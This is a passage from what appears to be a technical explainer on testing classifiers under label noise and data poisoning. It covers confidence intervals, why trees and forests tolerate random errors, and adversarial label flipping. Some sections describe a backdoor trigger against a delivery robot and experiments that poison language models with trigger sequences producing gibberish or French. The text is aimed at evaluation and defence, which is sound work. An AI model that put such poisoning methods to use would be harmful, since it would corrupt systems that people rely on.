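Here p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test cases. At p = 0.94 and n = 2,000, the standard error is 0.53 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the forest's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 95%. The formula assumes that errors on different images are independent. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the formula matched the variation observed in three classification tasks reasonably well.

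For a difference between two scores, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²) if the scores are independent. Applied to the MNIST results with 20% of the labels flipped, this gives:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, clean and corrupted | 7.05 | 1.07 | 6.6 |
| Forest, clean and corrupted | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Loss of logistic regression and loss of forest | 6.30 | 1.30 | 4.9 |
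| Loss of logistic regression and loss of SVM | 2.10 | 1.63 | 1.3 |

The last column is a *z-score*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls a z-score above 5 "beyond doubt", 1.96 the conventional standard and 1 very weak. By that scale, logistic regression clearly lost accuracy, and it lost more than the forest did. It is uncertain whether the forest lost any accuracy, which also explains why its losses don't rise steadily with the corruption rate. The results are also not enough to rank the two linear classifiers. In the backdoor experiment, only one of the 18 losses of clean accuracy passes the conventional standard (the SVM's 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST), and chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 comparisons.

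Khan and Abusaqer tested every classifier on the same images, so a paired comparison could show more clearly whether a loss was due to chance. Miller recommends computing the difference on each test case and then the standard error of those differences. The forest's 0.75-point loss is a net loss of 15 images. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 15 images went from right to wrong and none went the other way, but it could easily explain the loss if 100 went from right to wrong and 85 from wrong to right. Khan and Abusaqer report only totals, which are consistent with either case.

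Delivery robots are harder to test than image classifiers because someone has to stage every crossing. The simple interval is also unreliable at scores near 0 or 100%, since a policy that stops at all 100 crossings would have a standard error of zero. Gao and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or an exact one in such cases. For 95 stops out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 89 to 98%, so a policy that just reaches the company's minimum score may fail to stop at one crossing in nine.

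A test of 100 crossings is too small to check the company's limit of two lost stops. Gao and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% level. The same calculation for 99% and 97% gives about 770. The company could stage more crossings, or save money by testing the policies on recorded approaches and staging only a sample of them. Ten runs at the same kerb in the same light would provide less information than ten independent crossings, because their results tend to agree. In Miller's examples from language models, accounting for related test questions made the standard error up to three times larger.

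### More than one training run

A standard error based on test images accounts only for the variation that comes from the choice of test images. Khan and Abusaqer used a single seed, 42, so they have one sample of 8,000 training images, one draw of wrong labels at each rate and one training run per classifier. A different seed could have changed all three.

How much it would have changed them depends on the method. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) retrained several kinds of model on four datasets with 50 different training seeds, and then with 50 different splits into training and test data. Forests varied least between training seeds. On a dataset of telescope signals, changing the seed moved the forest's score by at most 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a neural network's by 0.0061. Changing the split moved both by about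 0.015. Similarly, Bouthillier and colleagues found that random starting values in neural networks generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data. So a different sample of images would probably matter more for Khan and Abusaqer's forest than a different training run.

Training runs can vary far more in other systems. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a language model with new seeds caused about twice as much variation as the choice of 1,000 test questions. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, describes a case in which a single run had about a 30% chance of failing badly. At that rate, the chance of seeing no bad failure is 17% with five runs (0.7⁵) and 3% with ten. Three to five seeds may be enough for a forest, but ten is a more sensible minimum for a policy trained by reinforcement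 learning.

Corruption can also make the outcome of training less predictable. Suppose training on the clean log with five seeds produces policies that stop at 99, 100, 98, 99 and 99 crossings, while training on the log with shifted timestamps produces policies that stop at 93, 91, 95, 84 and 92. The average loss is eight stops, but the company will deploy only one policy, which could be the one that stops at 84. The plot should therefore show every run, or at least the full range at each corruption rate.

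When two methods have similar results, Bouthillier and colleagues advise asking how likely one is to beat the other in a single run, as well as comparing their averages. They also recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible at once, which for a robustness test includes the choice of which records to corrupt. The clean and corrupted models should share the same seed and split, so that the corruption is the only planned difference between them.

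### An attack that never succeeds

Suppose the company brings the patterned bag to 100 crossings and the robot stops every time. The attack could still work occasionally. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

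The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, and becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, a hundred crossings without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, while ten rule out only rates above 26%. The two-sided Wilson interval in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) puts the limit for ten trials slightly higher, at 28%.

The same bound applies when an attack succeeds every time. Khan and Abusaqer's square made the forest misclassify all of about 1,800 MNIST images, so the square's failure rate on similar images is at most about 0.17%.

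The number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate rises quickly as the rate falls. Kaur calculates that excluding a rate of 1% at this level of confidence takes 299 trials without harm, and excluding 0.1% takes almost 3,000. Below that rate, small tests provide hardly any evidence. In Kaur's example, 520 harmless results are only slightly less likely at a true rate of 0.1% than at 0.05% (0.77 times as likely).

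The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions the system will meet later. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses an exact interval to bound how often a learned policy fails, draws a new starting state and new noise for each trial. A hundred passes with the same bag at one kerb would not justify a 3% limit for the whole city. The limit also doesn't apply to a more effective trigger than the one tested, because an attacker doesn't pick triggers at random.

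What counts as one trial depends on the question. Testing one trained policy on a hundred crossings measures how often that policy fails, but not how often the supplier's 30 recordings would produce a policy with a working backdoor, because another training run might turn out differently. For that second question, each training run is one trial, and ten runs without a working backdoor are still consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

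### Faults that spoil the comparison

Most learning methods have settings that an engineer chooses before training, such as the depth of the trees in a forest. The engineer normally tries several values and keeps the one that scores best on *validation data*, examples held back for this purpose. A tester who corrupts the data on purpose should take the validation data from the corrupted copy, unless the company will pay someone to check a validation set by hand. A company with a faulty log has no clean original, so if the tester validated on clean data, the company would choose worse settings and get a worse model than the tester measured.

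With random errors, corrupted validation data can still work well. If there are two categories and each label is wrong with probability η, a model with true accuracy a agrees with the labels at an average rate of

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a

As long as η is below 1/2, the more accurate model still gets the higher score, given enough examples. Systematic errors can reverse this ranking. With the shifted timestamps, for example, the engineer would choose the settings that best reproduce late braking.

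Corrupted test data causes the same problem and also directly affects the measured result. At η = 2%, a perfect model appears to be 98% accurate and a model with 95% accuracy scores 93.2%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 to 4.8 percentage points. Le Baher and colleagues wanted a method for detecting telecoms fraud, but they couldn't measure performance on their own data because nobody knew all its true labels, so they used public datasets. Sáez and colleagues point out that a benchmark can also contain errors nobody has counted, in which case a corruption rate of 0% only means that the tester added none.

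A method can look more robust than another only because it was tuned more. A researcher might try 200 settings for a new method and leave its rivals on their defaults. Bouthillier and colleagues cite work on recommender systems and other areas in which properly accounting for factors such as tuning changed the conclusions. They also repeated the search for settings 20 times with each of several search methods, using up to 200 trials per search, and found that the choice of settings caused about as much variation in the results as the random starting values did. Each method should therefore get the same number of trials on the same validation data. If the company would run a new search at every corruption rate in practice, the test should do so too.

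Khan and Abusaqer describe fixed settings for each classifier and don't mention searching for better ones. Logistic regression and the linear SVM both use weighted sums of pixels, yet the SVM scored six points lower on clean MNIST, which suggests its settings didn't suit the data. A stronger penalty on large weights might have raised its clean score and reduced its losses from wrong labels. The same could be true of logistic regression, so better tuning might narrow the gap between the linear classifiers and the forest.

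## How different classifiers respond to random label errors

Khan and Abusaqer's forest lost much less accuracy to wrong labels than their logistic regression did, probably in part because the two methods use labels very differently. The difference is easiest to see by starting with an ideal learner, which compares every possible rule with the training labels and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest.

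### Why the best rule stays the best

Take random classification noise with two categories and error probability η. A rule's *true error* R is the share of inputs that it puts in the wrong category. The rule disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is right and the label is wrong, or if the rule is wrong and the label is right. (If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two categories.) The expected rate of disagreement is therefore

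(1 − R)η + R(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)R

This is the earlier formula for noisy validation data, written for errors instead of accuracy, so the better rule again has the lower error rate on noisy labels as long as η is below 1/2. Diochnos explains that this is why a learner can minimise its disagreements with the noisy labels, a strategy known as *empirical risk minimisation*, without identifying which labels are wrong.

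Random label errors do shrink the measured gaps between rules. At η = 0.2, a rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23% of the labels, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The difference falls from five percentage points to three, so the learner needs more examples to detect it.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a number. If a learner measures a rule's disagreement on k independent examples, the chance that the result is off by ξ or more is at most 2e^(−2kξ²). Two rules whose true errors differ by g have disagreement rates that differ by (1 − 2η)g, and the learner will rank them correctly if each measurement is off by less than half of that. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough to have

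k = 2 ln(4/δ) / ((1 − 2η)²g²)

The data needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². For the rules with errors of 5% and 10%, and δ = 5%, this gives:

| Labels wrong | Disagreement of the better rule | Disagreement of the worse rule | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% | 3,500 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 3,800 |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 9,700 |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 88,000 |

The absolute numbers are on the high side because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, but the ratios are informative. With random errors in 2% of the labels, the delivery company needs about 9% more data, which it can easily collect. At 40%, it would need 25 times as much as with error-free labels. Comparing more rules takes relatively little extra data, since the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Choosing among a million rules takes about four times as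 many examples as choosing between two.

All this depends on both labels having the same error rate. Suppose annotators mislabel 60% of the stops in the delivery log as "continue" and make no other errors. Stops make up a tenth of the log, so a perfect policy disagrees with 6% of the labels, while a policy that never stops disagrees with only 4%. A learner that minimises disagreements would choose the policy that never stops.

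### Learners that minimise something else

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training labels can take an impractical amount of computing. One of Diochnos's hard cases is a very simple kind of rule, which outputs "yes" only if every condition on a list holds. Practical algorithms therefore use a loss that is easier to minimise.

The label y is +1 or −1, and the model computes a score f whose sign is its prediction. The *margin* z = y·f is positive when the prediction matches the label. Logistic regression minimises the average of ln(1 + e^(−z)), and an SVM uses max(0, 1 − z) plus a penalty on large weights. These losses are *convex*, which here means that as the score moves away from the label, each equal step adds at least as much loss as the one before. One label that contradicts a high-confidence prediction can therefore add more to the total loss than many labels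 that the model predicts correctly.

*Boosting* adds up many simple rules, often small decision trees, and gives each a weight. AdaBoost, the classic version, minimises the average of e^(−z), where z is the margin. In 2010 Long and Servedio proved that boosting with a convex loss can fail badly when labels contain random errors. For every such loss and any error rate above zero, there is a dataset that a weighted sum of simple rules classifies perfectly, but on which boosting with noisy labels does no better than random guessing. According to *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, the result applies to losses that are convex, slope downwards at z = 0 and approach zero for large margins.

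A small example modelled on their proof shows how this happens. It uses many copies of four images, A to D, all of which should be labelled "stop". The model computes the score a·x₁ + b·x₂ from two numbers for each image, and a positive score means "stop". With clean labels, the logistic loss leads to weights that classify all four images correctly. The last column gives the scores from the weights that minimise the loss when 10% of the copies of every image are mislabelled.

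| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Score with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

Training penalises a high score for A because some copies of A are mislabelled, so the weight a settles at about 2.45, and x₁ then adds only 0.05 to the scores of the other images. B has the largest x₂ and raises b to about 9.3, which makes the scores of C and D negative. The model now gets half of the images wrong. A learner that minimised the number of disagreements with the labels could set b to zero and get all four right.

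The model fails here because two weights can't give every kind of image its own score. The same loss would do no harm in a more flexible model. If the correct label is "stop" with probability p, the recorded label is "stop" with probability η + (1 − 2η)p, which is above 1/2 exactly when p is. So a linear model may lose accuracy to random errors that a flexible one would average out. This is probably one reason Khan and Abusaqer's linear classifiers lost more accuracy than their forest.

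Some losses avoid the problem altogether. The sigmoid loss φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z) has the property that φ(z) + φ(−z) = 1, so its expected value under random errors is

(1 − η)φ(z) + η(1 − φ(z)) = η + (1 − 2η)φ(z)

which is the formula for counting disagreements again. According to Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, the sigmoid loss meets a general condition for tolerating random errors, whereas the logistic and SVM losses do not. But the sigmoid loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. *Robust Minimax Boosting* also notes that methods with such losses can classify poorly even when every label is correct.

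### Voting in trees, forests and neighbourhoods

A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, such as whether the nearest obstacle is closer than 3 metres, until it reaches a *leaf*. The leaf outputs the most common label among the training examples that ended up there. If all of those examples have the same correct label, the leaf is wrong only when more than half of their recorded labels are wrong, and the chance of that falls quickly with the size of the leaf:

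| Examples in the leaf | Leaf wrong at 10% noise | At 30% noise | At 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 22% | 35% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 8% | 25% |
| 101 | almost never | 0.001% | 2% |

The training algorithm also uses noisy labels to choose the tree's questions. A common criterion is *Gini impurity*, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one category in a group of examples. The algorithm picks the question that reduces impurity the most. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, in large samples, random errors multiply the reduction from every question by the same factor, (1 − 2η)², so the best question still ranks first. At 30% noise that factor is 0.16, so the algorithm is more likely to pick a worse question by chance in a small group. A criterion based on entropy doesn't have this guarantee. Ghosh and colleagues construct a case in which 40% noise reverses the order of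 two questions, though they rarely saw this in simulations.

These guarantees need many examples at every step, and a tree that keeps splitting until each leaf contains a single category doesn't meet that condition. It puts many of the wrong labels in tiny leaves of their own, and new inputs that land in those leaves get the wrong answer. An engineer can prevent this by setting a minimum leaf size, but a leaf with 101 examples covers a larger range of situations and may mix cases that need different decisions.

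Forests reduce the damage without giving up as much detail. If each tree trains on a sample drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset, the sample omits about 37% of the examples, so any given wrong label is missing from the training data of more than a third of the trees. The other trees may reproduce the error, but each tree groups a new input with different training examples, so the final vote depends on many more labels than any one leaf contains. If eleven trees each made independent errors 30% of the time, their majority would be wrong only 8% of the time. Real trees share much of their training data, so their errors are not independent and the improvement is smaller.

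*Nearest-neighbour* classifiers find the k training examples most similar to a new input and output their most common label. The table of leaves therefore applies to them too, as long as all k neighbours truly belong to the same category. With k = 1, the classifier outputs the nearest example's label even if that label is wrong. A larger k protects against label errors but blurs the boundary between categories.

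An SVM can average over nearby examples in a similar way if it uses a *kernel*, a measure of similarity that allows curved boundaries. *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Cannings, Fan and Samworth that nearest neighbours and kernel SVMs can be robust to label noise, but adds that such methods learn less efficiently when the labels are clean.

Older comparisons broadly fit this pattern. Ghosh and colleagues summarise one from 2010, by Nettleton and colleagues, in which decision trees withstood label noise better than SVMs and logistic regression, and naive Bayes did better still. Naive Bayes estimates how often each value of a single feature occurs in each category, so every estimate averages over a large part of the data. The comparison is too old to include today's boosted trees or pretrained models, so it is a poor guide to choosing among current methods.

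### Models that memorise wrong labels

*Gradient boosting* adds trees one at a time and trains each new tree on the errors left by the previous ones. Suppose the model gives "stop" a probability of 90% in some situation. A record labelled "stop" leaves an error of 0.1, and a record wrongly labelled "continue" leaves an error of −0.9. If nine correct records and one wrong record fall in the same leaf, their errors cancel and the model stays at 90%. But a later tree may separate the wrong record from its neighbours, perhaps by a tiny difference in speed, and the model will then start to fit the wrong label.

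*ITBoost* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a boosted model whose boundary between two categories breaks into fragments as label noise rises from 10% to 30%. The algorithm can't simply ignore large errors, because correctly labelled but difficult examples produce them too. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk may look just like a labelling mistake.

Neural networks can memorise even more. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) reported that standard image networks could perfectly fit a training set of 50,000 images in which every label was random. Such a network has learned nothing that applies to new images. When only a few labels are wrong, a network usually learns the common pattern before it fits the individual mistakes, because the correct examples all push its parameters in similar directions. Engineers can therefore often limit the damage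 by ending training when the score on validation data stops improving.

An engineer who knows the noise rate η can also check for memorisation directly. A perfect rule agrees with only 1 − η of the noisy training labels, or 98% if 2% are wrong, so a policy that matches 99.9% of them must have memorised most of the errors. The harm depends on how many new inputs each memorised error affects. If the policy gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, 2% wrong labels cause about 2% wrong decisions, but if each error affects only the mislabelled image itself, decisions on new inputs hardly change.

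### Boosting methods designed for wrong labels

*Robust Minimax Boosting* proposes RMBoost, a method that limits how much any single example can matter. It maximises the average margin while keeping every score between −1/2 and 1/2. The average margin is a convenient target because random label errors at rate η only multiply its expected value by 1 − 2η. The paper proves that, with enough data, label errors that occur at the same rate for every input and label don't affect RMBoost's accuracy.

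The experiments compared nine boosting methods, all with default settings, on eight datasets of 540 to 1,055 examples. Each result is an average over 100 random splits, with a tenth of the data held back for testing. The table shows five of the methods, with clean error rates averaged over the eight datasets.

| Method | Error with clean labels | Added error with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 3.9 points |
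| LogitBoost (logistic loss) | 18.7% | 3.3 points |
| BrownBoost (designed for noise) | 19.9% | 2.7 points |
| XGBoost with a quadratic loss | 21.4% | 1.7 points |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 1.7 points |

XGBoost with a quadratic loss was one of the two most robust methods by this measure, but at 10% noise it made more errors than AdaBoost (about 23% against 22%) because its error rate was already higher without added noise. At 20% noise, XGBoost did better, with about 24% errors against 27% for AdaBoost. A company that expects few label errors should therefore not choose a method just because its accuracy falls little at high noise rates.

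The amount of data seems to matter as well. On three other datasets, with 5,000 training examples from each, 20% wrong labels added about three percentage points to AdaBoost's error, compared with almost nine on the small datasets. The 1/(1 − 2η)² rule would predict this smaller increase, though the larger datasets may also differ in other ways.

ITBoost, the method that Su and colleagues propose, tries to tell wrong labels from hard examples by recording, after each new tree, whether an example's error is positive or negative. It scores the irregularity of this sequence from 0 to 1 and multiplies the example's weight by e^(−irregularity). Even the most suspicious example, with a score of 1, keeps 37% of its weight, so ITBoost reduces the influence of such examples without removing them.

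Su and colleagues tested ITBoost on Jasmine, a public dataset with 2,984 examples and 144 features. They added random label errors at equal and unequal rates for the two categories, and separately added noise to the features. In their charts, ITBoost stays ahead of the standard boosting methods and of TabPFN, a pretrained model, as the noise increases. But ITBoost was already more accurate on clean data, at 91.8% against 83.2% for TabPFN and 80.9% for the best of the other boosting methods. Its high scores under noise could therefore come largely from its higher accuracy before any noise was added. Su and colleagues also left out other noise-resistant methods, such as RobustBoost, because they found no maintained open-source versions.

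The theory also has a gap, because Su and colleagues base their analysis on the logistic loss. With that loss, an example's error always has the same sign as its label, so the recorded sequence never changes and carries no information. The idea can work only with a loss such as squared error, where the score can overshoot the label. Su and colleagues also exclude systematic noise because it produces steady sequences like those of hard examples, so ITBoost offers no protection against the delivery log's timestamp error.

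### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its developers trained it once, on about 130 million synthetic tables. To classify a new case, it takes the user's whole training table and that case as input and outputs a probability, without adjusting its parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe this as approximate Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs the many rules that could have produced the table. If so, it should usually treat an isolated wrong label as noise, because a rule that makes an exception for one example is less plausible. Such a model would suit the delivery robot's distance and speed readings but not its raw camera images.

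Zhang and colleagues tested TabPFNv2, which its developers have since updated, on two kinds of simulated data with five features. They flipped 10 to 40% of the training labels, tested on 10,000 clean examples, and repeated everything 1,000 times. At 30% noise and at least 5,000 training examples, TabPFN nearly matched the best possible classifier. It was also more robust than nearest neighbours in most settings. With small training sets, it did much worse at 40% noise than at 30%, as expected, because that increase in noise quadruples the amount of data needed.

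The test also included *linear discriminant analysis*, which models each category as a bell-shaped cloud of points. In one simulation, 90% of the examples belonged to category 1 and 10% to category 0. After 30% of the labels were flipped, 79% of the examples labelled 0 really belonged to category 1, so the method fitted its cloud for category 0 mostly to examples from category 1. The method showed no robustness in this simulation, although it is an efficient choice for the same data with clean labels.

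In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested TabPFN on a synthetic table with 6,000 rows and 16 features, only two of which carried information about the label. They flipped up to 35% of the labels and found no decline in ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a random example of one category a higher score than a random example of the other. They tested no other method, and a forest might have done just as well on such an easy problem.

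ROC-AUC also does not measure how far random label errors push predicted probabilities towards 1/2, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which these errors leave unchanged. At 35% noise, a model that predicts the noisy labels accurately outputs 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 65% when the true probability is 99%. If the delivery robot drives on only when "path clear" has a probability of at least 90%, it will never move, even though its ROC-AUC is as high as before. A test should therefore use the same threshold as the robot.

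A newer pretrained model, TabICLv2, beats heavily tuned boosted trees on large public benchmarks. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that the model and a version of TabPFN are also "quite robust" to added label noise compared with tree-based models.

Su and colleagues found less encouraging results on Jasmine, where TabPFN did better than the standard boosting methods but its performance still declined clearly, especially when the error rates for the two categories were very unequal. Jasmine has half as many examples as Hu and Ghelichi's table and nine times as many features, so correct labels do less to offset each wrong one. Unequal error rates can also make the wrong label more common than the right one, in which case extra data doesn't help.

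Synthetic tests may also overstate how well these models perform, because the models were trained on synthetic tables. Zhang and colleagues found that, even with clean data, TabPFN did much worse than ordinary linear regression at predicting a number from 100 equally important features, however many examples it received. They suspect that such tables were rare in its training data. Before relying on TabPFN or TabICLv2, the company should test the model on the company's own sensor readings and compare it with a forest trained on the same noisy labels.

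## Why chosen corruption can do more damage than random corruption

Many classifiers remain accurate despite random label errors because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones almost everywhere in the data. An attacker who introduces the same number of errors can concentrate them where they form a majority, or place them where a single error has more effect on the model. The extra damage depends on what the attacker can choose and how the learner combines its examples.

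### How far one example can move the result

Suppose a distance sensor takes 101 readings of 10 metres, and someone replaces one of them with 1,020. The mean doubles to (100 × 10 + 1,020)/101 = 20 metres. The median, the middle reading after sorting, stays at 10.

The *influence* of an example is the change in the result when that example changes. A single reading can have unlimited influence on the mean, but not on the median. The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move the result as far as they like. For 101 readings, the breakdown point is 1/101 for the mean and 51/101 for the median.

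An attacker can still move the median a little, and can usually move it further than random corruption would by choosing which readings to corrupt. Suppose there are 101 readings, all different, and ten of them become huge. If the ten are picked at random, about five come from the lower half, and the median moves from the 51st smallest original reading to about the 56th. If an attacker picks all ten from the lower half, the median moves to the 61st.

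In linear models, an example's influence also depends on its input. For example, fitting the line y = bx by least squares gives b = Σxy/Σx². With 100 points at x = 1, y = 1 and one point at x = 10, y = 10, the slope is 1. Reversing the sign of y at one of the ordinary points lowers the slope only to 0.99, but reversing it at the distant point lowers the slope to 0. Statisticians call the extra influence of an unusual input *leverage*. An attacker who can change only the labels can use it to do far more harm than random label errors would.

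Logistic regression limits the effect of a wrong label but not the effect of the input. Each example changes the weights in proportion to (p − y)x, where y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability of a 1. The size of p − y is never more than 1, but x can be any size. An SVM with the popular *RBF kernel* limits both. Each training example gets a weight of at most C, a constant that the engineer chooses, and the kernel's similarity between two inputs is at most 1, so one example contributes at most C to any score.

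Twenty corrupted examples can contribute 20 times as much as one if they all push the model in the same direction. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, flipped 20 of 200 training labels in an artificial dataset and raised the test error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. They point out that a bounded kernel protects against extreme inputs, but an attacker who only flips labels doesn't need them. The kernel's flexible decision boundary may even make the attack easier, because a few well-placed flips can change its shape.

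A training example's influence on a decision tree is mostly local. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) explain in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* that flipping one label rarely changes the tree's first question, because all the training examples help determine it. Each question further down depends on fewer examples, so one flip is more likely to change it and everything below it.

A leaf takes a majority vote, so it resists corruption much as the median does. If a leaf contains 11 examples that all have the same correct label, the attacker has to flip six of them. Random errors in 10% of the labels do that in only 0.03% of leaves, but an attacker with the same budget can flip exactly six labels in some leaves and none in the others, which makes 18% of the leaves wrong (0.10 × 11/6). Larger leaves protect against random errors but not against this attacker, who can corrupt nearly 20%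 of the leaves if each contains 101 examples. (This assumes that the flips leave the tree's questions unchanged.)

The same arithmetic applies to the delivery robot, whose 800,000 training records include 8,000 stops for cyclists. Random errors in 0.5% of all labels, or 4,000 records, would leave about 99.5% of the cyclist records correct. An attacker who put 4,001 errors in the cyclist records would make most of their labels wrong.

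### Which choices help the attacker

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can spoil the predictions for a share of inputs almost twice as large as the share of labels flipped. Diochnos proves this for rules that depend only on how many of an input's yes/no features are "yes". The attacker groups the inputs by that number, picks groups that together contain slightly more than a share ε of all inputs, and flips just over half of the labels in each. A learner that minimises its disagreements with the labels then gets every input in those groups wrong, although the attacker has changed only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels.

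The attacker gains nothing if chance picks the examples and the attacker only decides whether to flip each label. Diochnos presents Sloan's result for a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If one of its candidate rules is perfect, the learner needs no more data in this case than it would with random errors at the same rate. This is because the perfect rule's lead over a bad rule grows or stays the same whenever the attacker leaves a label correct.

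The delivery company can apply Sloan's result by assigning stops to its four annotators at random, so that a dishonest annotator controls only a random quarter of them. The company then needs at most about four times as much data as it would with error-free labels, because 1/(1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 4. If the annotators instead divide the stops among themselves, the dishonest one can ask for all the cyclists. The factor of four is a rough guide, because real learners only approximately minimise disagreements and the 50 records of one stop are nearly identical, but random assignment is still an easy precaution.

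Random selection offers less protection if the attacker can rewrite the inputs as well. This is malicious noise, for which Kearns and Li proved a limit: no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the corrupted share reaches

ε/(1 + ε)

The proof, which Diochnos gives in a simplified form, constructs two cases that have different correct answers but produce the same data. In an example with ε = 5%, 95% of what the robot sees is ordinary pavement and 5% is a new kind of flashing sign. The correct command at the sign could be "stop" or "continue", and the robot can learn which only from the data. The company collects 10,500 records, and by chance the attacker gains control of 500 of them (4.8%). The attacker replaces each one with an image of the sign and the wrong command.

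Of the 10,000 honest records, about 500 show the sign with the correct command. The log therefore contains about 500 signs labelled "stop" and 500 labelled "continue", whichever command is correct. Any fixed rule the learner picks is wrong if the other command is the correct one, and in that case the robot makes the wrong decision in 5% of the situations it meets. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

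An attacker who can also pick the records needs only half as many. Flipping 250 of 500 correct labels leaves equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, just as adding 500 wrong ones would. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee in these last two cases if the learner always gives the same answer for the same input. The table adds the two cases in which only labels change and chance picks the examples. The corrupted share is η.

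| What the attacker controls | Lowest error a learner can guarantee | At η = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because labels flip at random | Close to 0 with enough data | Close to 0 |
| Whether to flip the label, on examples that chance picks | Close to 0 with enough data | Close to 0 |
| The input and the label, on examples that chance picks | η/(1 − η) | 5.3% |
| Which examples to change, and how | 2η | 10% |

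These are worst cases. If no situation in the log is as rare and ambiguous as the flashing sign, a learner may do much better.

The limits also assume unlimited computing time. Blanc and colleagues asked how much an attacker gains by choosing which examples to corrupt when the learner must finish in a reasonable time. If the learner must work for every possible distribution of inputs, the gain is small. Any efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at some rate can be converted into one that tolerates chosen corruption at the same rate, though its error rises by roughly that rate.

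If the distribution of inputs is fixed, an attacker's gain from choosing which examples to corrupt can be arbitrarily large. For any factor, say 100, there is a learning problem that an efficient learner can solve accurately under malicious noise at some rate, while no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy when an attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, even if they corrupt only a hundredth as many. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and the learning problems are artificial, so it doesn't show that delivery robots face such a gap. But it means that no single safety factor can convert a result for randomly placed corruption into one for chosen corruption. For learners that ignore contradictory examples (the same input with both labels), Blanc and colleagues show that a factor of about two in the corruption rate is enough.

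### How the loss grows with the poison rate

A company that has tested a poison rate of 10% may want to estimate the damage at 1%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that, under smooth conditions, the added loss on clean data grows with the square of the poison rate.

The sensor readings show why. If a share ε of the readings is 1,020 and the rest are 10, the mean is 10 + 1,010ε. Its squared error is (1,010ε)², which is 100 for one bad reading in 101 and 400 for two. In general, a small share of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Before the poisoning, the clean loss was at its lowest point, where its slope is zero, so a small move adds loss in proportion to the square of the distance. With a single parameter, the added loss is approximately

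ε²g²G/(2H²)

Here g measures how strongly the poison pulls on the parameter, H is the curvature of the clean training loss, and G is the curvature of the loss on clean test data. An attacker can choose poison with a large g, or poison that pulls in a direction where H is small, meaning the training data hardly constrains the model. As long as the poison stays the same at every poisoning rate and the smoothness conditions hold, a better choice of poison increases the damage, but the damage still grows with the square of the rate.

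The conditions are that the losses are smooth, that training reaches a minimum and that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Halder and colleagues became interested in these conditions because their own language models followed a different curve. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, with poisoned sequences inserted at random places. Each sequence was a user's message containing a trigger, followed by a reply in gibberish or French. They then measured the models' *perplexity* on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises as a model gets worse. Its relative increase was roughly proportional to εᵃ, but the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

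Their proposed explanation is that the loss is almost flat in many directions and that training stops before the model has settled in them. With longer training, the model learns more from the clean data in those directions, but it also absorbs more of the poison. If the remaining clean error falls with training time T as T^(−β) and the influence of the poison grows as T^γ, the added loss at the point where the two balance is proportional to

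ε^(2β/(β + γ))

For example, β = 2 and γ = 1 give an exponent of 4/3. Halder and colleagues found evidence of many nearly flat directions in a model with 168 million parameters. But they present the link to their training runs as a hypothesis, which assumes that those runs ended near the balance point.

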